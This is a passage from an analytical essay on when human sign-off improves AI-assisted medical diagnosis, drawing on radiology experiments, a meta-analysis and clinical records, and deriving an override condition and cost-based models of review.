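The estimated weights are averages, and the weight given to the AI varies between radiologists. About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues became more accurate with the AI. If a hospital could tell in advance which radiologists would benefit, it could show the AI's output only to them.

In *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment and found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who gained from using it. Martin notes that they measured accuracy in two ways, by the error in radiologists' probabilities and by AUC, and found no consistent relationship between either measure and the gain from AI.

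Martin looked at all 227 radiologists and added another trait, how well they judge their own accuracy. A radiologist who gives a condition a probability of 0.2 is 80% confident that it is absent. If a radiologist averages 95% confidence but only 90% of their answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is five percentage points. Martin measured accuracy and this gap on the radiologist's other patients so that an unusually bad unaided reading would not distort the comparison.

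Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those who judged themselves more accurately gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in self-judgement was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points (p = 0.026), nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points in Martin's analysis. Among radiologists who judged themselves equally well, those who were one standard deviation more accurate without the AI gained 0.69 points less (p = 0.005), presumably because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

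This may explain why skill alone predicts so little. Martin's figures imply that more accurate radiologists also tend to be better at judging themselves. They have less room to improve but seem to use the AI better, and these effects partly cancel out. When Martin left self-judgement out of the analysis, the relationship between accuracy and gain shrank by half, to 0.34 points, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.052).

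The result for self-judgement is only suggestive. It points the same way in all of Martin's checks, but several are too imprecise to rule out chance. When radiologists had the clinical history, as they normally would, the extra gain was only 0.26 points (p = 0.24). The gain was also statistically uncertain under another common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy (p = 0.24). These are associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge themselves better would make the AI more useful. Martin also measured changes in accuracy, not the weight each radiologist gave the AI, so radiologists who know their own limits may gain for reasons unrelated to that weight.

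## Do other studies find the same, in experiments and in clinics?

On average, people who use an AI more accurate than themselves do better than they would alone, but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did slightly worse, since they were no more accurate with the AI than without it.

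### A hundred experiments

Every experiment measured how well the human did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many tested several arrangements, so Vaccaro and colleagues had 370 comparisons to combine. Some experiments counted correct answers and others measured the size of errors or the quality of a text, so the researchers had to put the results on one scale.

They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

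| Human with AI, compared with | Experiments included | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of human and AI | Human was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of human and AI | AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for sign-off. Humans and AI together outperformed either alone when the human was stronger. When the AI was stronger, involving a human lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, even though the humans did much better with the AI than alone (+0.74). The human made the final decision in over 95% of the arrangements.

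One team in the collection ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

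Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the hotel-review result could also have a simpler explanation. Someone who is right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake is close to guessing, and may have had almost nothing to add to the AI's judgment.

Results varied widely between experiments, and almost all of that variation (97.7%) reflects real differences, not chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular job. Tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most diagnosis, averaged −0.27. Tasks where people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, averaged +0.19, but this is based on only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference.

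### Objections to the average

The most developed criticism is that participants had no chance to learn how good the AI was. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

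Compared with the better of the human and the AI alone, the average result was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People may need to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers before explanations can help them. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

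Even if feedback works, a hospital would struggle to supply it. An experiment can show participants the right answer a second after they decide, but a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient they cleared.

An anonymous referee raised a different objection to an early draft, in a report reproduced in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people insist on human supervision in high-stakes work because they fear rare but serious errors, which a comparison of average performance doesn't capture. An error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. The published version covers many more experiments but still compares averages, so the objection stands. But it supports human sign-off only if reviewers catch the AI's errors, and the mammography studies below give reason to doubt that they do.

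Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments tested simple classifiers and predate the leading language models. If newer systems outperform people more often, the relevant results are those from experiments where the AI was better. But nobody knows whether people use a fluent language model in the same way as a classifier's score.

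### When the human informs the AI

In all but a few of these experiments, the AI advised and the human decided. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) also tried the reverse in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*.

Parts of some brain tumours brighten on an MRI scan after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast dye. This helps surgeons plan an operation, but allergies or poor kidney function can rule out the dye. Eleven consultant radiologists in London looked at scans taken before the injection and predicted whether the scan taken afterwards would show a brightened tumour. Each read 100 cases with and without the prediction of a model trained for the task. Every patient had received the dye, so the predictions could be checked against the later scan rather than a panel's reading of the earlier images.

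In the reverse arrangement, the researchers gave the model the radiologist's prediction and stated confidence, and the model revised its own prediction. They scored all four arrangements by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
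| Radiologist with model | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| Model with radiologist's input | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

(The radiologists' published sensitivity and specificity imply slightly lower figures, 0.657 alone and 0.730 with the model, but the order of the four arrangements is the same.)

The first three rows show the same pattern as the meta-analysis. The model's prediction helped 8 of the 11 radiologists, but as a group they closed only about a third of the gap between themselves and the model.

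The fourth row is a counterexample to the idea that a weaker human can only make a stronger AI worse. The radiologists' input raised the model's specificity from 72.7% to 77.9% and lowered its sensitivity by one point, so it mainly removed false alarms. The gain is small and could be due to chance because the two intervals overlap so much, although it appeared in both of the groups into which the researchers split the cases. It is also about what one would expect from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the calculated ideal combination of radiologist and AI was only a little better than the AI alone.

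Ruffle and colleagues conclude that patients may benefit most from AI that draws on human experts. By their own figures, most of the benefit comes from the model, but the radiologist adds a little when software decides how much weight to give each opinion. This arrangement isn't sign-off, because the radiologist can't override anything.

### Following the AI into error

Giving the AI too little weight does harm only when the AI is right. Two mammography studies looked at what happens when it is wrong.

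Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recruited 10 readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with Lunit's own errors, including 14 cancers that it had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked.

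On the 14 missed cancers, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers cleared more of these women when they could see the AI's mistaken marks.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the breast radiologist Paola Clauser interprets this as good judgement when the AI added false marks and automation bias when marks were missing. But the readers may instead have taken low scores as reassurance. The software marked any area that scored 10 or more, so some of its false alarms had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers marked something for recall on this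 mammogram without the AI, and only two did with it. If the low scores reassured them, then in both groups of cases the readers became less willing to recall a woman when the AI marked nothing or gave only low scores, which happened to be right for the healthy women but wrong for those with cancer.

Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The lower rate is consistent with a less thorough search, but a 6% difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity.

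The study is a small pilot with one product, and according to Hall its readers had little experience with AI. The AI session always came second. Most importantly, the set was designed so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the results don't show whether readers would do better or worse overall with this AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, found that radiologists were more accurate with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI's marks are right, but it risks missing a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

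In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares the result of Taib and colleagues with a study published a week later, in which AI helped general radiologists detect cancer at a rate closer to that of specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to who was reading with the AI. The choice of cases probably matters at least as much, because a set filled with an AI's errors will make its influence look bad.

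Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published an earlier, similar study to that of Taib and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in 2023. They told 27 radiologists that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The researchers had made the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

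| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading unaided, so each of these gaps combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated. Still, the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms the system had labelled wrongly, so experience alone is not much protection.

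### Advice from language models

Studies of language models have found both kinds of mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents (doctors in training) assessed breast imaging cases alongside a language model's estimate of the cancer risk. In half of the 300 assessments, the researchers had deliberately made the estimate wrong. For example, they changed the estimate for one benign case from low to intermediate.

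The residents chose the correct next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Their accuracy on the BI-RADS category also fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.060). The loss was mostly among residents early in their training, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed steady. Experience helped more here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why.

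Doctors can also fail to use a language model's correct answers. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians were not radiologists, and the model is now old.

### How one reader can show both mistakes

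A single doctor with fixed habits can appear to trust an automated system both too little (automation neglect) and too much (automation bias), because experimenters measure the two on different cases.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 0.40 probability that a patient has a disease and, like the typical participant in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, acts on anything above one third. The AI then reports nothing suspicious, which we assume it does four times as often for healthy patients as for patients with the disease (a likelihood ratio of 0.25). A perfect reasoner would drop to 0.14. A radiologist who gives the AI only 0.26 of the correct weight, as estimated for the radiologists in that experiment, drops to 0.32. This is automation neglect, but 0.32 is below one third, so the radiologist no longer acts. If the patient does have the disease, the case is recorded as a diagnosis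 lost because the radiologist followed a wrong AI.

Anyone who gives the AI any weight, even a perfect reasoner, will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so a fall in accuracy on those cases doesn't show that readers trust it too much. To show automation bias in the sense of excessive weight, a study has to measure both what readers gain when the AI is right and what they lose when it is wrong. The studies by Taib and Dratsch and their colleagues establish that experienced readers follow wrong advice, which is important for anyone relying on sign-off to catch errors, but not that these readers would be better off trusting the AI less.

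The weight a reader gives the AI can also change from case to case. A reader may rely heavily on the absence of a mark, which gives them nothing to inspect, while discounting a mark that they can inspect and reject. An unmarked scan can also lead them to search less, which weakens their own evidence. The formula in the previous section does not include this effect, because it treats the radiologist's view as already formed when the AI's reading arrives.

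Readers may treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions when an AI read first and when a human did. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Despite the closer scrutiny, final accuracy was lower with the AI reading first (80.8%) than with a human reading first (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

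### Lung scans in daily practice

All of this evidence comes from tests in which nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors studied real decisions, using 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism signed by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system from 2012 to 2024. The hospitals introduced the AI at different times between 2019 and 2022, so the evidence about working with it comes from 62,915 scans and 187 radiologists.

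When the AI flagged a possible embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the queue, displayed an orange alert, and offered a preview with the suspicious area highlighted. The radiologist then wrote and signed the report as usual. Radiologists agreed with 97.2% of the AI's negative results and 84.1% of its positive ones. Some difference between these rates is reasonable because only about one scan in ten shows an embolism.

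The share of positive AI results that radiologists rejected fell early on from 30% to 12%, then levelled off. The data can't show whether the radiologists had overcome their automation neglect, because the study had no diagnostic standard. It compared the AI's result with the diagnosis in the signed report, and the two could agree but both be wrong. The radiologist had also usually seen the alert before signing, so the report isn't an independent check on it.

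Suppose the AI raises 100 alerts a year, 88 correct and 12 false. In the first year, the radiologists reject all 12 false alerts, but also 18 that flagged real embolisms.

| | First year | Second year, if they learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts rejected, of 100 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms caught, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Real embolisms dismissed, of 88 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
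| Total errors | 18 | 0 | 14 |

In the "learned" column, the radiologists have learned which alerts to believe. In the "deferred" column, they have only become less inclined to argue, and reject fewer alerts, both correct and false. The hospital's records would show the same fall from 30% to 12% in either case. Deference even reduces total errors in this example, because most of the alerts the radiologists had been rejecting were correct. But the deferring radiologists now catch fewer than half of the AI's false alarms, and their sign-off is supposed to catch such errors.

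Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors consider both explanations and don't choose between them. They add a third, that radiologists may worry about being blamed for dismissing an alert that turns out to be right. Changes in who was reading the scans could also have contributed.

Other outcomes in the records are inconclusive. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and mortality hardly changed. The AI may have made little difference, or its gains and losses may have cancelled out. The mix of patients also changed, as the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

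Second scans look like a better test, but they are also hard to interpret. When a radiologist rejected an alert and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no embolism on the second scan in 65.4% of cases, and both found one in 30.8%. This might suggest that the rejection was right about two times in three. But the percentages fit a group of only 26 patients, and doctors rescan the patients they are still worried about. An embolism could also have formed or dissolved between the scans. When the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, just over half of the patients rescanned were clear according to both, which could mean that the first diagnosis was wrong or that treatment had worked.

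The radiologists did not all converge either. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Among the most sceptical 5%, the rate started at 65% or more, dropped to about 30% by the second year, and climbed back to around 50% by the fifth. Some of this is noise, because a typical radiologist read only five or six of these scans a month and so saw perhaps seven alerts a year.

The software also recorded whether radiologists hovered over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so least, for about 8% of alerts, agreed with 80.8% of the AI's positive results, almost exactly the same share as those who did so most, for about 45% of alerts. The first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second checking it closely, a difference that their agreement rates don't show. To find out which reviewers were catching errors, a hospital would need an independent diagnosis for a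 sample of alerts, including some that the radiologists had accepted.

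## When does the power to override make the result more accurate?

Some overrides correct the system's errors and others introduce new ones. Whether review helps depends on how common each kind is and how often the system is right.

### The override condition

The simplest case is a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, because overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let p be the probability that the system is right. The reviewer overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Then

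accuracy with review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

The system alone has accuracy p. Review adds (1 − p)h by correcting errors and takes away pf by introducing them, so it helps only if

h/f > p/(1 − p)

The power to override makes the result more accurate when the reviewer overrides wrong answers at a high enough rate compared with right ones. The ratio of the two rates must exceed the number of right answers the system gives for each wrong one. A system that is right 80% of the time gives four, so the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

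Suppose a reviewer overrides half of the system's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a ratio of 10.

| System alone | Bar | With this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.9275 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.9455 |

Once the system's accuracy passes about 0.91, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, even if they review in the same way as before. In 1,000 cases from a system with an accuracy of 0.95, they correct 25 errors and introduce about 48.

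Since h can't exceed 1, f also has a limit above which a reviewer can't improve accuracy, even by catching every error. The limit is 5.3% for a system with an accuracy of 0.95 and 1% for one at 0.99. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people reached an accuracy of 0.76 with help from a model that scored 0.90 alone. To score that low, they must have rejected at least about 15% of the model's right answers, which is above the 11% limit for a model that accurate.

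The bar can also differ between a system's positive and negative results. In the invented example of 1,000 chest scans at the start, 45 of the AI's 83 flags were right, so the bar for overriding a flag is 1.2. But 912 of the 917 scans it cleared were healthy, so the bar for overriding a clearance is 182.

### Seven clinical tasks

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate h and f if an override is defined as any final answer that differs from the AI's.

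| Task | AI alone | h | f | h/f | Bar | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 0.70 | 28.6% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 0.83 | 48.6% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.78 |
| Knee MRI | 0.80 | 66.3% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 0.81 | 39.4% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 0.80 | 62.8% | 10.4% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
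| Colorectal lesions | 0.73 | 41.8% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.78 | 85.9% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 0.88 |

The ratio exceeds the threshold in exactly the three tasks where clinicians improved on the AI. This follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't test the condition, but the table does show how review failed in the other four. Radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors, while endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions caught only 42%. Yet the radiologists made the result worse, because they also overrode one in five of the AI's correct answers.

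In the top four tasks the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and in the bottom three it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts fit this explanation poorly, because in all four of those tasks the clinicians made more harmful overrides than useful ones and would have done better by overriding the AI less.

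Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used a simulated AI. The clinicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to give it up than someone who approves a finished result.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overriding a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula takes no account of broken legs, which are rare, but anyone can see that this one will probably keep him at home.

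A reviewer can improve on a much better predictor in broken-leg cases, where the reviewer knows a rare but decisive fact that the formula lacks. But the reviewer must not mistake too many ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of its 50 errors involve such a fact. A reviewer who overrides it in only those 10 cases raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96. If the reviewer also overrides 20 cases that the system got right, accuracy falls to 0.94.

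Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research on clinicians and statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones and made the results less accurate overall. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding the formula more sparingly, but said nobody had studied this adequately.

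### Errors the reviewer shares with the system

In the broken-leg example, overriding helps because the reviewer has information that the formula lacks. When the reviewer and the system work from the same evidence, they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In the colorectal study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the endoscopists' first answers, given without the AI, were right in 86% of the cases that the AI got right and only 52% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both figures would have been about 77%, the endoscopists' overall accuracy.

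In the spinal X-ray study, the clinicians' unaided accuracy was almost the same on cases the AI got right (79%) and cases it got wrong (78%). They also caught a larger share of the AI's errors than clinicians in any of the other studies. However, the study included only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays.

Shared errors lower h because a reviewer who has made the same mistake as the system sees nothing to object to. In the example of 1,000 chest scans, the radiologist shares 20 of the AI's 43 errors, so h can't exceed 53% unless the radiologist overrides answers they agree with. If 40 of the errors were shared, the limit would be 7%.

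A less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes from the AI can improve on it only by overriding selectively. If the radiologist overrode the AI at every disagreement, the result would be the radiologist's own 67 errors. Suppose instead that the radiologist overrides only when very sure, and does so in 12 of the 23 disagreements where they are right and 5 of the 47 where they are wrong. Total errors fall from 43 to 36. The radiologist catches only 28% of the AI's errors, but h/f is 53, well above the bar of 22.

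### How much evidence to demand before overriding

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the system. The theory separates sensitivity, how well the reviewer can tell errors from right answers, from response bias, how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

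To measure both, a researcher could give reviewers a set of outputs already known to be right or wrong and count the overrides. This yields h and f directly. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the reviewer with h = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the two positions are 0 and −1.64, so d′ is 1.64. A reviewer who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would override both equally often and have a d′ of zero.

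Reviewers with the same d′ can differ in h and f, depending on how much evidence they demand before overriding. Demanding more lowers both, but it lowers f proportionally more. We can calculate the most accurate threshold under the standard assumption that the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. For the system at 0.80, this reviewer's threshold is already almost ideal. For the system at 0.95, the best threshold gives h = 17% and f = 0.45%, which raises accuracy with review from 0.9275 to 0.954.

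So this reviewer makes the better system's results less accurate by overriding them on evidence that justified overriding only the weaker system. The calculation supports the conjecture by Dawes, Faust and Meehl that overriding sparingly could help, but the gain is only 0.4 percentage points. To achieve it, the reviewer would have to override about one result in 80 and let five out of six errors through.

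Reviewers may not realise that their threshold for evidence has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool can change how much evidence its users demand without changing their accuracy or how often they agree with the AI. In that study, subject expertise did not protect people from the effect.

The two shares are also hard to measure in real work. A thousand results from a system with an accuracy of 0.95 contain about 50 errors, so a measured h of 50% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Researchers can plant extra errors to get a more precise figure, but this makes errors more common than they are in real work. Human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in an argument about supervising AI output. A test in which half of the results are wrong may therefore overstate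 the share of errors the reviewer would catch in practice.

For the same reason, h may fall as the system improves, a possibility left out of the table of one reviewer and four systems. If the reviewer caught 30% of the errors of the system with 0.95 accuracy, instead of half, and f stayed the same, accuracy would be 0.9175. In practice f might fall too, since people who rarely meet an error may object less often overall.

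Counting errors also requires agreement on what an error is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) repeats an example from Langer and colleagues in which a system picks candidates for job interviews. It invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who objects could be correcting an error or introducing one, depending on the standard of fairness, and the system's provider and the employer using it may apply different standards.

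### When there are many possible answers

If a task has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can correctly reject the system's answer and replace it with another wrong one. Let r be the share of overridden wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with the right one. The condition becomes

hr/f > p/(1 − p)

r can be low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. When participants saw the AI's two leading answers and rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. If the hypothetical reviewer did no better, they would lower the system's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.789 instead of raising it to 0.86. The questions in that study were probably harder than average, so r should be higher in many other settings.

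Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, used AI models as the reviewer and separately counted the errors that overrides corrected and introduced. Each of three models answered 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times, and its most frequent answer to each question stood unless enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy, so the change in accuracy is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number of cases.

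When the eight further attempts came from a less accurate model and five or six had to agree for an override, the overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. When seven or eight had to agree, the overrides corrected more errors than they introduced, but only two questions had unanimous overrides. The effect on accuracy was uncertain at every setting. Even when the second model was more accurate, combining the two did not clearly beat using that model alone.

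Overrides based on computer programs did better. When the original model wrote eight programs to solve a problem and at least six produced the same new answer, the overrides corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A calculation may be a better reason to override than another opinion, but Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the programs caused the improvement.

### When some errors cost more than others

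Accuracy counts every error equally, but releasing a wrong result can be much worse than holding back a right one. A reviewer who only has to block a result also doesn't need to know the right answer, so r no longer matters. Suppose that passing a wrong result costs L, blocking a right one costs K, and the other outcomes cost nothing. The expected loss per result is

(1 − p)(1 − h)L + pfK

and review lowers it if

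h/f > pK/((1 − p)L)

For the system at 0.95, the bar is 19 if K and L are equal and 1.9 if L is ten times K. The reviewer with a ratio of 10 meets only the second bar.

An organisation that worries only about releasing errors could also reject everything. The table gives the expected loss per result, in units of K, for the system at 0.95.

| Cost of passing a wrong result | System alone | With the reviewer | Reject everything |
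|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 10K | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 25K | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 50K | 2.50 | 1.30 | 0.95 |

Using the reviewer is the best of the three policies when a wrong result does between 1.9 and about 36 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. Below that range, the reviewer blocks too many correct results. Above it, the errors the reviewer misses do so much harm that the organisation would do better not to use the system.

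High stakes justify review only if the reviewer can tell wrong results from right ones. A reviewer who rejected a random 10% of results would have a ratio of 1, and at 10K would raise the expected loss from 0.50K to about 0.55K. The relevant h is the share of costly errors that the reviewer catches, which could be lower than the share of all errors caught if the costly ones are unusual or hard to see.

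The costs also change how much evidence the reviewer should demand. At 10K, the invented reviewer's best threshold is lower than their present one. With that lower threshold, they would catch 67% of the errors and block 11% of the right results, for an expected loss of 0.27K. The share of results handled correctly would fall to 0.876, so a reviewer who is doing this job well can score worse on simple accuracy than no reviewer.

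These figures don't include the reviewer's time. At 10K, the reviewer with the original threshold saves 0.20K per result, so the review is worthwhile only if reviewing a result costs less than a fifth as much as blocking a good one.

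## Is it better to help the reviewer or to divide the cases?

An organisation whose reviewers override too many of the AI's right answers and too few of its wrong ones can help them tell the two apart. Or it can delegate, which means sending each case to either the AI or a person instead of having people review everything. Attempts to help reviewers have produced small gains at best. Delegation does better in calculations and in one large experiment, but the gain in the experiment was also modest, and nobody catches the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone.

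### Telling radiologists how well they have done

Radiologists rarely find out how often they were right to overrule an AI, so giving them that feedback is an obvious thing to try. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tried it with eight radiologists from the US and Europe who were looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The AI gave a yes or no and outlined any suspicious area. Biopsies had established which patients had clinically significant cancer, so the diagnostic standard did not depend on other radiologists' opinions.

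In the first study, each radiologist read 75 scans. For each one, they gave an initial diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, they received a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how often changing their mind had helped or hurt. They had to answer a question about these figures before they could continue. They then read 100 scans with the AI's answer visible from the start. Fifty of these came from the first study, which allows a direct comparison.

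| | Accuracy on the 50 shared scans |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 62.5% |
| Radiologist with AI, before feedback | 65.7% |
| Radiologist with AI, after feedback | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The AI helped a little, but the feedback made no detectable difference. The drop of one percentage point after the feedback amounts to half a scan per radiologist.

A useful aid would make radiologists accept more of the AI's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones. The published figures for the full sets of scans are detailed enough to estimate both.

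| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers overridden (h) | 35% | 32% |
| Right AI answers overridden (f) | 20% | 18% |
| h/f | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bar that h/f must exceed | 2.3 | 3.2 |

After the feedback, radiologists accepted slightly more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and were no better at telling them apart. They fell further below the bar because the AI happened to be more accurate on the second set of scans. This comparison is rough, since half of the scans in the second set were new.

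The summary may have been the wrong kind of feedback. Radiologists who learn that the AI is more accurate than they are can defer to it more often, but totals don't show them which scans it gets wrong. The study also introduced the feedback at the same time as it began showing the AI's answer first, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

When radiologists see the AI's answer seems to matter. In the first study, they initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans and changed their minds on fewer than five. Committing to an answer first keeps the radiologist's reading independent, but it may also make them reluctant to change that answer. It also takes longer. The median time on the shared scans was 145 seconds when the AI's answer came second, 116 seconds when it came first, and 123 seconds for a radiologist alone.

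### Asking several radiologists

Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' decisions by majority vote, using their stated confidence to break ties. In the first study, the radiologists' vote was right on 55 of the 75 scans with AI and 51 without it, while the AI alone was right on 52. In the second study, the vote with AI was right on 75 of 100 scans and the AI alone on 76.

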